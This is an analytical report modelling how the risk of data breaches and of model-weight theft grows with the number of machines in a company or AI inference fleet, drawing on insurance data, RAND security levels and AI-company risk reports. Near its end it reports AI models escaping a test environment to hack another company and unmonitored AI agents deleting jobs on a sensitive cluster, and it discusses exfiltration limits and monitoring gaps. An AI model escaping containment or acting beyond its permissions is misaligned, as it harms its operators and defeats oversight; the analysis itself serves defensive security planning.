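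Security may reduce breaches more than these comparisons suggest, because large firms also face more determined attackers. In a version of Baksy and Caratelli's model where attackers put the same effort into every firm, security spending fell, most of all at the largest firms. If real firms behave the same way, part of large firms' extra security only offsets the extra attention they get from attackers, and β reflects the net effect of the two.

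### Attackers choose their targets

A criminal who wants money has to choose targets that pay. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, expresses this as a condition:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting failed ones, and C is the cost, including that of finding victims and turning access into money. Herley writes mainly about the Internet's two billion individual users, who greatly outnumber attackers, but the condition applies equally to firms.

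Herley distinguishes attacks by how their costs grow. Mass phishing is scalable, because doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost. An attack that requires research on each victim costs in proportion to the number of victims. For example, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that guessing a password from the name of the user's dog may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Attackers who spend effort on each target must therefore pick unusually valuable ones. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this rules out the vast majority of people, because wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. Company revenue is concentrated too, so by the same reasoning such attackers should favour large firms.

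The profit condition gives an exponent if we also assume that attackers who pursue the same firm share the gain, G, and that more of them join until each one's share just covers the cost, C (own calculation). The number of attacks is then G / C. If the gain grows with firm size as N^s, so does the number of attacks, and β equals s.

Insurance data give a rough idea of s. The average cost of an incident grows as revenue to the power 0.15 to 0.60 at the three insurers discussed earlier, and to the power 0.76 in NetDiligence's claims. If criminals' gains grew at the same rate as victims' losses, β would be between 0.15 and 0.76, close to the range in the breach data. The agreement is only suggestive, since much of a victim's loss is legal fees and lost business, which the attacker doesn't receive. Baksy and Caratelli assume that the gain is a fixed share of the firm's output (s = 1), so in their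 model large firms' protection comes mainly from defence.

The cost of an attack determines which firms attackers ignore. Suppose the expected gain is $500 from a firm with 10 employees and $10,000 from one with 1,000. If an attack costs $1,000, the larger firm attracts ten attacks and the smaller one none. If the cost falls to $100, the larger firm attracts 100 and the smaller one five, so attacks scale with headcount to the power of 0.65 between the two firms. The smaller firm's share of attacks rises from nothing to about 5%.

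Attackers also bear the cost of finding worthwhile targets. In Herley's analysis, they need a visible sign that is at least T / d times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest, where T is the share of attacks that must pay off and d is the share of the population worth attacking. If one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and one attack in 20 must pay off, the sign must be 500 times as common. If attacks become ten times cheaper, so that only one in 200 must pay off, the sign need only be 50 times as common (own calculation). Size is an obvious sign of a company's value, which gives attackers with high costs another reason to concentrate on large firms.

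The British survey fits the prediction about effort. Its exponent is 0.14 for phishing, which criminals can send in bulk, compared with 0.30 for impersonation and 0.37 for ransomware. At-Bay's ransomware exponent fell from 0.49 to 0.40 as a group that chose victims by their remote-access device became prominent. Both differences are small but in the predicted direction.

The profit condition does not apply to every attacker. Baksy and Caratelli cite a University of Maryland database in which 89% of attacks on American firms between 2014 and 2023 had a financial motive and about 3% were espionage (the 3% is our own calculation). Spies want the stolen information itself, so they don't need to turn access into money. The number of espionage attacks should depend on what information a firm holds, and revenue or headcount may be a poor measure of that.

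### Cheaper attacks since September 2026

Attacks have recently been getting cheaper. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes AI-assisted attacks on organizations in many sectors. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. Attackers combine cheap AI models with software designed for authorized security testing. These tools search all of a target's internet-facing machines for weaknesses and try to exploit them in quick succession.

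The weaknesses are not new. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency's warning that a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The AI tools are also noisy, so defenders who are watching can detect them easily.

Attackers probably still face meaningful financial constraints when they choose targets, although Johnson writes that they no longer do. Herley argues that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target continuously, and that turning access into money is often harder than gaining it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes an early example of that difficulty, a ransomware attack known as JadePuffer in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds. But the model may have made up the payment address, so a ransom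 might have reached nobody, and the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that allowed recovery.

It isn't clear whether cheaper attacks will raise or lower β. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, attackers who can make each attack stronger concentrate on large firms, and a fivefold increase in strength raises the share of firms under attack by only about 13%. A fivefold increase in how easily attackers can reach firms spreads attacks to small and medium firms and raises the share almost eightfold. The NCSC describes faster and cheaper use of known methods, which is closer to the second case and would lower β.

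Exhaustive searching has the opposite effect, because it makes the number of machines matter much more than it did when attackers could check only a few. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a forgotten key on it. A person with time to check 50 machines has about a 5% chance of finding a key, whether the firm has 100 machines or 10,000. A tool that checks every machine has about a 10% chance at the smaller firm and is almost certain to find one at the larger (own calculation).

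No one has yet measured a change in β. The surveys, claims and breach records behind the exponents in the earlier sections all predate September 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that even on 3 November, experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Black Kite, a company that assesses suppliers' security, provides one possible baseline for detecting a change. In its count of 13,336 disclosed incidents since January 2023, firms with $10 million to $1 billion in revenue made up 73% of ransomware victims in North America and Europe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three-quarters of Ransomware Attacks Target Mid-Market Firms* reports that this share barely moved. If cheap attacks are reaching smaller firms, those with revenue below $10 million should start to make up a larger share of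 victims. However, the count can't be used to calculate an incident rate, and it would miss small victims whose attacks never became public.

### Machines that share failures

The third explanation needs no assumptions about what attackers want. A common cause is a single failure, such as a stolen administrator credential, that exposes many machines at once. Let a be the number of breaches a year that start with a common cause, and suppose it doesn't depend on the number of machines. Let b be the number of breaches a year that start with an independent fault in any one machine, such as a forgotten test server. N machines contribute b × N of these, and the rates of the two kinds of breach add up:

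λ(N) = a + bN

This isn't a power law, so it has no single exponent. Its local exponent is the percentage by which the rate rises when N rises by 1%:

local exponent = (N / λ) × dλ/dN = bN / (a + bN)

The result is also the share of breaches that start with an independent fault. In a small organization, nearly all breaches have a common cause, so adding machines hardly changes the total. With enough machines, independent faults start nearly all breaches, and the total grows almost in proportion to the number of machines. The table uses illustrative values, a = 0.02 and b = 0.000001.

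| Machines | Breaches per year | Breaches per year per million machines | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 21 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

A low exponent measured at small sizes may therefore not hold at larger ones. Fitting a power law to only the first two rows of the table gives a β of 0.15. Extending that fit to a million machines gives 0.06 breaches a year, about a seventeenth of the true figure (own calculation). The rate per machine falls throughout the table, so a falling rate doesn't mean that the total has stopped growing.

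Data on ordinary firms do not show the rise in the exponent that this model predicts. If a and b are constant, the model's local exponent rises from 0.09 to 0.91 over a hundredfold range of sizes centered on the size where it equals 0.5. In At-Bay's claims data, the exponent is about 0.50 between small and medium firms and 0.52 between medium and large ones. In the Dutch survey, it is 0.44, 0.19 and 0.32 between successive size classes, from smallest to largest, assuming headcounts of 4, 20, 100 and 1,000 (own calculation). Public records by revenue show no steady rise either. But these sources measure size by revenue or employees instead of machines, and RiskRecon's published figures by number of systems cover only the smallest and largest companies.

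Common causes probably become more frequent as firms grow, since a larger firm has more administrators whose credentials an attacker could steal. If their rate grows as N^α, the model becomes

λ(N) = aN^α + bN

The local exponent is now an average of α and 1, weighted by each kind of breach's share of the total. If α is 0.4 and the local exponent at some size is 0.5, independent faults start one in six breaches at that size. The exponent would be 0.43 at a tenth of that size and 0.86 at a hundred times that size (own calculation). Existing data could easily miss the difference between 0.43 and 0.5, so the steady exponents among ordinary firms don't rule out faster growth in breach rates at sizes beyond those in the data.

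The value of b depends on how alike the machines are. If a company copies 10,000 servers from one template, they all share the template's flaws, and another copy adds no new ones. Independent faults come from differences between machines, such as a missed update or a setting someone changed by hand. The number of distinct configurations may therefore be a better measure of size than the number of machines. A company that runs many identical servers would have a lower b than one that has collected old systems for decades.

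### One intrusion into many machines

Breach records count incidents rather than machines, so if an attacker breaks into 30 servers through the same flaw in one afternoon, the victim reports one breach.

Suppose an organization faces J attack campaigns a year, and each campaign tries every machine with a chance p of getting into any one of them. The number of machines broken into is J × p × N, which is proportional to size. The number of incidents is the number of campaigns that get into at least one machine:

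λ(N) = J × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With one campaign every two years and a p of one in 1,000, an organization with 100 machines has 0.05 incidents a year, one with 1,000 has 0.32 and one with 10,000 has 0.50. The exponent is 0.82 for the first step and 0.20 for the second (own calculation). Once every campaign succeeds, adding machines doesn't increase the number of incidents. The exponent therefore falls with size, whereas in the a + bN model it rises. Public records from around 2009 show the exponent falling from 1.03 to 0.68 as revenue increases, but more complete reporting at large firms could also cause this fall.

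Long incidents can also hide later ones, because an investigation may count two breaches as one if the second intruder arrives before the victim has dealt with the first. If the true rate is λ breaches a year, and each incident lasts a fraction D of a year and hides any others in that time, the recorded rate is λ / (1 + λD). Baksy and Caratelli estimate that breaches last 68 days on average, though they also cite an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain one. The effect matters for very large organizations but hardly at all for ordinary firms. At 0.1 breaches a year, the local exponent falls by 2% with the shorter duration and 6% with the longer, while at two breaches a year it falls by 27% and 57% (own calculation).

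If break-ins are proportional to the number of machines and each intruder reaches more machines in a larger network, incidents still grow in proportion to the number of machines, while affected machines grow faster. Spread can therefore explain why incidents grow more slowly than affected machines, but not, by itself, why break-ins per machine decline. In American hospital systems, for example, ransomware attacks started only about a third as often per hospital as at independent hospitals, a difference that better defence or attackers' choices have to explain.

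### Could complexity make growth faster than proportional?

Internal connections between machines mainly affect how far an intruder gets, not how often one gets in, so they are a better reason to expect larger breaches than more frequent ones. Some arguments still suggest that β should be above 1, because large networks are harder to understand and have more possible connections per machine. A network of 100 machines has 4,950 possible pairs, while one of 10,000 has about 50 million. If every pair carried the same risk, a hundredfold increase in machines would bring about 10,000 times as many breaches, an exponent of about 2 (own calculation), but most machines cannot reach most others.

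Another argument starts from a textbook principle, quoted by Herley, that defenders should assume an intruder will try every possible way in. A persistent attacker needs only one weak machine, so the defender has to secure them all. If each machine independently has probability p of being weak, the chance that none of N machines is weak is (1 − p)^N, which soon becomes tiny as N grows. However, the expected number of weak machines is p × N, so this reasoning gives at most proportional growth. Herley objects that few organizations face an attacker who will keep trying regardless of cost. The principle is most relevant where a successful break-in is worth almost any effort to the attacker.

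β exceeds 1 only if the risk per machine rises with size. That could happen if organizations lose track of a larger share of their machines as they grow. Johnson reports that the NCSC and many security experts trace today's weaknesses to decades of technical debt, the postponed upgrades and repairs that leave organizations with outdated and unmonitored systems. If 1% of machines are in that state in a network of 1,000 and 2% in a network of 100,000, and all breaches start on those machines, β is 1.15 (own calculation). Cyentia found fewer visible flaws per machine in larger firms, which suggests that risk per machine falls with size. But an outside scan may fail to link a forgotten server to its owner, so Cyentia's scans could miss the neglected machines.

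Differences between the parts of an organization have a similar effect. Tanriverdi and colleagues found more breaches in hospital systems whose members had more complex software and partnerships, and large organizations usually have more variety of this kind than small ones. Stronger attackers could also raise β. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, when each attack becomes more powerful, its chance of success rises mainly against large firms, which struggle to keep up. Still, no dataset on breaches of whole organizations gives an exponent clearly above 1.

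## What the findings say about theft of model weights

No dataset measures how the risk of weight theft changes with the number of machines in an inference fleet. Using a scaling exponent from ordinary companies assumes that a fleet behaves like them. But a fleet differs from ordinary companies in what the thief wants, how the organization grows, who attacks it and how much its machines vary.

### One file on every machine

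The breach data cover break-ins to any kind of data. A thief who wants a model needs only one file, and every replica contains a full copy of it. The number of machines is therefore a better measure of a thief's opportunities than it is in an ordinary company, where many machines hold nothing worth stealing. This should push β up towards 1, as with hosting providers.

The gain from stealing model weights, however, doesn't grow with the number of machines. A company that serves a model from 100,000 machines has no more to steal than one that serves the same model from 1,000, because a second copy is worthless to someone who has the first. If attackers choose targets by profit, the number of attempts grows only as fast as the gain, so adding machines doesn't attract more attempts, which pushes β down.

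A large model may not fit on one machine. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, each machine held about half of the weights, so a thief would need to breach two machines with different halves, though these could belong to different replicas. Suppose each machine has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being breached each year, and one thief is behind every breach. The chance of losing both halves in a year is about 1 in 4 million with 1,000 machines and about 1 in 400 with 100,000, so it grows roughly with the square of the number of machines (an exponent of about 2; own calculation). If each machine held all the weights, the chance of theft with 100,000 machines would be about 10%. Splitting the weights makes theft of the whole model much less likely, but the risk grows faster as machines are added. RAND also warns that even a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous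 capabilities, so stealing one half might be enough to do harm.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the large size of the weights file and the predictable kind of data a model sends out as defenders' two main advantages. The attacker's main advantage is that a lot of data leaves the machines legitimately, because users make an enormous number of requests each day.

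Outbound traffic grows with the number of machines, which weakens any limit set per machine. RAND's example of an output limit for a server that holds weights is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, 1 terabyte would take 285 years to leave one machine. An intruder who controlled 1,000 machines and took a different part from each would need 104 days, or 25 hours with 100,000 machines (own calculation). This raises β unless the company also limits the fleet's total output. RAND's example of a total limit is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, but that is for research use, and a public service has to send out far more. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about whether output limits work and whether they would harm legitimate use.

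### One organization that grows

The exponents in the breach data come from comparing organizations, but a company that plans to add machines needs to know how its own risk will change. Large firms have often had many years to build up their security. If an AI company expands its fleet faster than its security team can adapt, its exponent β will be higher than these comparisons suggest.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects growth to make its weights harder to protect. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, one reason is that new machines come online at several providers, some with less mature security than others. Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defences, and weight theft to become more attractive as the company closes off other ways to copy a model's abilities.

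Better attackers and a stronger motive raise the risk at every fleet size, so they increase the constant c and leave β unchanged. Their effect is hard to separate from the effect of growth when both occur at once. Suppose the risk at any given size doubles every year, and a fleet grows a hundredfold in three years. Even if β were 0, the fleet's risk would be eight times as high at the end, and someone who compared only the start and end would estimate a β of 0.45 (own calculation).

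A company can also add servers without adding the employees and suppliers that usually come with them. Insiders and business partners caused 30% of the breaches in RiskRecon's data, so β should be lower for a company that adds only machines than it is in the comparisons.

### States as well as criminals

Most attackers in the breach data want money, but governments may also want model weights. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system should withstand. These attackers range from amateurs at SL1 to the most capable states, running top-priority operations, at SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

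Attackers like these raise the level of risk, but their effect on β depends on how well the company's shared systems resist them. The table compares two hypothetical attackers (own calculation). Each mounts one campaign a year, in which it tries to breach the shared control systems and then every machine.

| | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chance against the shared systems | 0.1% | 50% |
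| Chance against each machine | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of theft with 1,000 machines | 0.2% | 50% |
| Chance of theft with 100,000 machines | 9.6% | 82% |
| β | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The exponent β is lower for the state attacker because it would probably succeed whatever the size of the fleet, so a low β does not indicate safety.

State hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals may be shrinking. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, in a September 2026 study of how people misuse its models, concluded that AI has removed that advantage. If so, past breaches understate what criminals can now do against a fleet of any size.

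### Near-identical machines

The machines in an AI fleet have much more in common than most companies' machines, which usually differ in age, software and purpose. *CloakLM* (2026) puts NVIDIA's share of the market for accelerators, the chips that run AI models, at about 92%, and notes that the weights in use stay the same across millions of requests. Machines this similar share most of their flaws, like servers copied from one template, and this pushes β down.

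RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. A company that runs OpenSSL on 1,000 machines faces the same 21 flaws as one that runs it on 100,000.

Large fleets are probably less uniform than small ones, though, because providers have to rent chips in many places and share data centers with other companies. Suppose a fleet grows from 1,000 machines with one configuration to 100,000 machines with five. If the risk is proportional to the number of configurations, it rises fivefold, and β is 0.35 (own calculation). Identical software also doesn't stop a technician from tampering with one machine, so some of the risk must still grow with the number of machines.

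### Four routes to the weights

Splitting the risk by route gives a better forecast than choosing a single exponent. The formula below extends the a + bN model with terms for people and sites:

λ = a + hH + sS + bN

Here a is the rate of theft through shared control systems, such as administrator accounts and the software that distributes the weights. H is the number of people with access, S the number of sites and N the number of machines, and h, s and b are the rates of theft per person, site and machine. In the table, the fleet grows from 1,000 to 100,000 machines, the number of people with access triples and the number of sites rises from 2 to 20. All the values are illustrative.

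| Route | Thefts per year, 1,000 machines | Multiplies by | Thefts per year, 100,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control systems | 0.0020 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| People with access | 0.0015 | 3 | 0.0045 |
| Sites | 0.0010 | 10 | 0.0100 |
| Independent faults in machines | 0.0005 | 100 | 0.0500 |
| Total | 0.0050 | 13 | 0.0665 |

The total rises 13-fold, which gives a β of 0.56 (own calculation). Independent faults account for a tenth of the risk in the small fleet and three-quarters of it in the large one. Their share in the small fleet affects β more than anything else in the table. With the other routes in the same proportions to one another, β would be 0.33 if that share were 1% and 0.86 if it were 50%.

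No public data give that share for an inference fleet. Data on breaches by number of internet-facing systems suggest an exponent of at most 0.67 for ordinary companies, but these data combine all four routes.

Copies of the weights outside the fleet belong to the shared control systems route, because their number need not change when the company adds machines. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. The theft of such a laptop would have the same effect regardless of the fleet's size.

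The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company could not secure the weights without drastically cutting that number, for instance to a few dozen. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

The number of insiders who could steal model weights is difficult to estimate. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* discusses Anthropic's decision not to promise protection against "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Habryka had expected this group to number 50 to 100 people, but estimates 2,000 to 3,000 if it includes staff of the cloud companies that host the machines. An Anthropic employee replied that insiders at the company would outnumber those outside it, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners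 had authorized access. If the risk is proportional to headcount, choosing between Habryka's two estimates changes the rate of insider theft by a factor of 20 to 60 (own calculation). The choice also affects β, because the number of cloud technicians grows with the number of data centers.

Each site that holds a model's weights adds to the risk of theft, and some sites may add more than others. Habryka infers from the regions where Claude is available that its weights are stored in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers, and argues that the weights can be no safer than those providers' own security allows. Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applies the same level of protection in all of them.

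A few weak sites can account for much of the total risk. In the table, each site contributes 0.0005 thefts a year. If 3 of the 20 sites had five times that risk, the combined rate would rise from 0.010 to 0.016, and those three would account for nearly half of it (own calculation). Among American hospital systems, ransomware attacks scale with the number of hospitals with a rough exponent of 0.43, which suggests that central management can keep risk from growing in proportion to the number of sites. But most of those attacks were probably the work of criminals who had no interest in one particular file.

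### Limits on copies and access

RAND advised in 2024 that companies keep the weights in few places. At SL2, a company should centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. At SL3, employees can't make their own copies, and a full copy for a new data center needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND reasoned that even comprehensive security fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

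These rules mainly prevent stray copies, a part of the risk that does not grow with the size of the fleet. They let a company make as many approved copies as it decides it needs for its public service.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard from March 2026 goes further. Computers with direct access to the weights must sit in isolated zones, each confined to a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Every site has to meet all the requirements, so expansion can't add a weak site. But the draft describes a network for training models and internal company use that has no outside connection, and a public inference fleet could not operate that way.

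The draft aims to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms can't do this alone, because they need isolated sites at secure locations and help from counterintelligence services, and because much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company that pays. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach that level.

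Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the third level in its own scale, presents them as a defence against attackers who don't work for a state. The safeguards include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, lists of approved software and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic leaves sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attack methods out of scope, and says that no leading AI developer can currently stop them.

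Many of the ten controls protect shared systems or restrict what people can do. If they halved the risk from both of these routes in the earlier table, the total would fall from 0.0050 to 0.0033 thefts a year in the small fleet and from 0.0665 to 0.0633 in the large one. β would rise from 0.56 to 0.64, even though the company would be safer at both sizes (own calculation).

Two-person approval also makes the risk from staff grow faster as more people get access. If 100 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance a year of helping a thief, the expected number of helpers is 0.1 a year. The expected number of pairs of helpers is only 0.005, assuming that people are recruited independently and any two could act together. With 300 people, the expected number of helpers triples to 0.3, while that of pairs rises ninefold to 0.045 (own calculation). A company that relies on two-person approval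 therefore has a strong reason to give few people access.

### Growth from 1,000 to 100,000 machines

The evidence doesn't settle β for a fleet, so the table gives a range of estimates. It shows the annual probability of theft after a fleet grows from 1,000 to 100,000 machines, for three starting rates (own calculation). The rates are assumptions and don't come from data. The middle column starts from 0.5% a year, or 0.005 expected thefts.

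| β | Rate multiplies by | Start at 0.05% a year | Start at 0.5% a year | Start at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.13% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 63 | 3.1% | 27% | 96% |
| 1 | 100 | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

A β of 0 describes a fleet whose weights thieves can reach only through shared systems. A β of 0.5 is typical of public breaches and insurance claims, and 0.9 is close to the value for phishing sites at hosting providers. For a fleet of near-identical machines under central control, β seems more likely to fall in the lower half of this range, but rapid expansion across several providers could push it into the upper half.

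The starting rate matters as much as the exponent. A fleet that starts at 5% a year with a β of 0 ends up with the same risk as one that starts at 0.5% with a β of 0.5. Expert opinion doesn't narrow down the starting rate much. Habryka guessed there was about a 6% chance that, within a year, Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights from machines it hosts. A member of Anthropic's staff thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft. If Habryka's guess were right and one attempt in twelve succeeded, these thefts alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk (own calculation).

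Annual figures also understate the risk over the life of a model. At 0.05 thefts a year, the middle case in the table, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 22% (own calculation).

### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counted at least one case by early 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model it had given to early customers. In both cases the weights leaked through people who had received a copy, so the relevant measure of size was the number of recipients, and the cases provide no evidence about the effect of the number of machines.

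No theft of weights from an inference fleet appears to have become public by early December 2026. Several incidents that year came close to the subject without being thefts of weights:

- In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that no one had reached the weights, according to ai.rud.is.
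- In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reports. This was an intrusion, but not a confirmed theft of weights.
- In September, American security agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which copies some of its abilities without the file.

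Distillation uses the public service, so it depends on how many requests attackers can make, not on how many machines they can break into. Theft of research methods depends even less on machines. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that people can share some of it in a brief conversation.

### What a clean record proves

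When no thefts have occurred, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If thefts occur independently at a rate of λ per fleet per year, the chance of seeing none in T fleet-years is exp(−λT). The limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

A fleet-year is one fleet running for one year, so five companies with clean records for three years would have 15 fleet-years between them. The table shows how little can be concluded from such a record (own calculation).

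| Fleet-years without a theft | Upper limit on thefts per fleet per year | Annual probability at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 15 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 600 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The five companies would need to go 120 years without a recorded theft to show that the rate is no higher than the 0.5% a year in the fleet calculation.

The limit also holds only if every theft becomes known. If only half do, the limit doubles. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a theft takes two years to become known, only the first of the three years without a known theft counts, so the five companies have 5 fleet-years instead of 15 and the limit rises to 0.6 (own calculation).

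A record without thefts cannot be used to estimate β. If neither the small fleets nor the large ones have had a theft, the two-group formula requires dividing zero by zero. A Poisson regression cannot estimate β either, because any exponent fits the data perfectly if c is close enough to zero.

The record could help estimate β only if the starting rate were known. Suppose the rate were 0.5% a year at 1,000 machines, and fleets of 100,000 machines had gone 5 fleet-years without a theft. If β were 1, the expected number of thefts would be 2.5, and the chance of none would be 8% (own calculation). Even these data would not rule out proportional growth at the usual 5% level.

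### Data that would settle the exponent

Thefts of model weights are too rare for counts of them to be useful, but near misses may be common enough. A near miss could be unauthorized software on a machine that holds weights, a stolen credential that would have given access to them, or a blocked attempt to send out an unusually large amount of data. Companies would need to use the same definitions and count only once any incident that affects many machines. They would also need to record how many machines, sites, configurations and people with access they had at the time.

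A modest number of near misses would be enough to estimate β, the exponent relating their frequency to fleet size. Suppose fleets of 1,000 machines had 10 near misses and fleets of 100,000 had 40 over the same number of fleet-years. β would be 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.45 (own calculation). Over-dispersion would widen the interval. Sorting the near misses by route would be more useful, because it would show what share comes from independent faults.

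Near misses have their own reporting bias, because a company can count only those it detects. If the share it detected fell by half as its fleet grew from 1,000 to 100,000 machines, the estimate of β would be 0.15 too low (own calculation). Anthropic has had gaps in detection. According to ai.rud.is, AI agents that the company's monitoring didn't cover deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

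Tests on randomly chosen machines would avoid part of this problem, because they don't depend on detecting real attackers. For SL4, RAND already recommends that companies try to extract their own weights. If testers found no machine-specific fault on 300 machines, the rule of three would put the share of faulty machines below 1%. A fleet of 100,000 could still have up to 1,000 faulty machines (own calculation), so the sample would have to grow with the fleet.

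Near misses also predict thefts only if about the same share of them would have succeeded at every fleet size. Details of how far each intruder got would help check this.

Mandatory reporting could provide some of the data. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require AI companies to report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days, according to The Decoder. Estimating the scaling exponent would also require reports of near misses, and every company, including those without incidents, would have to report how many machines it runs.
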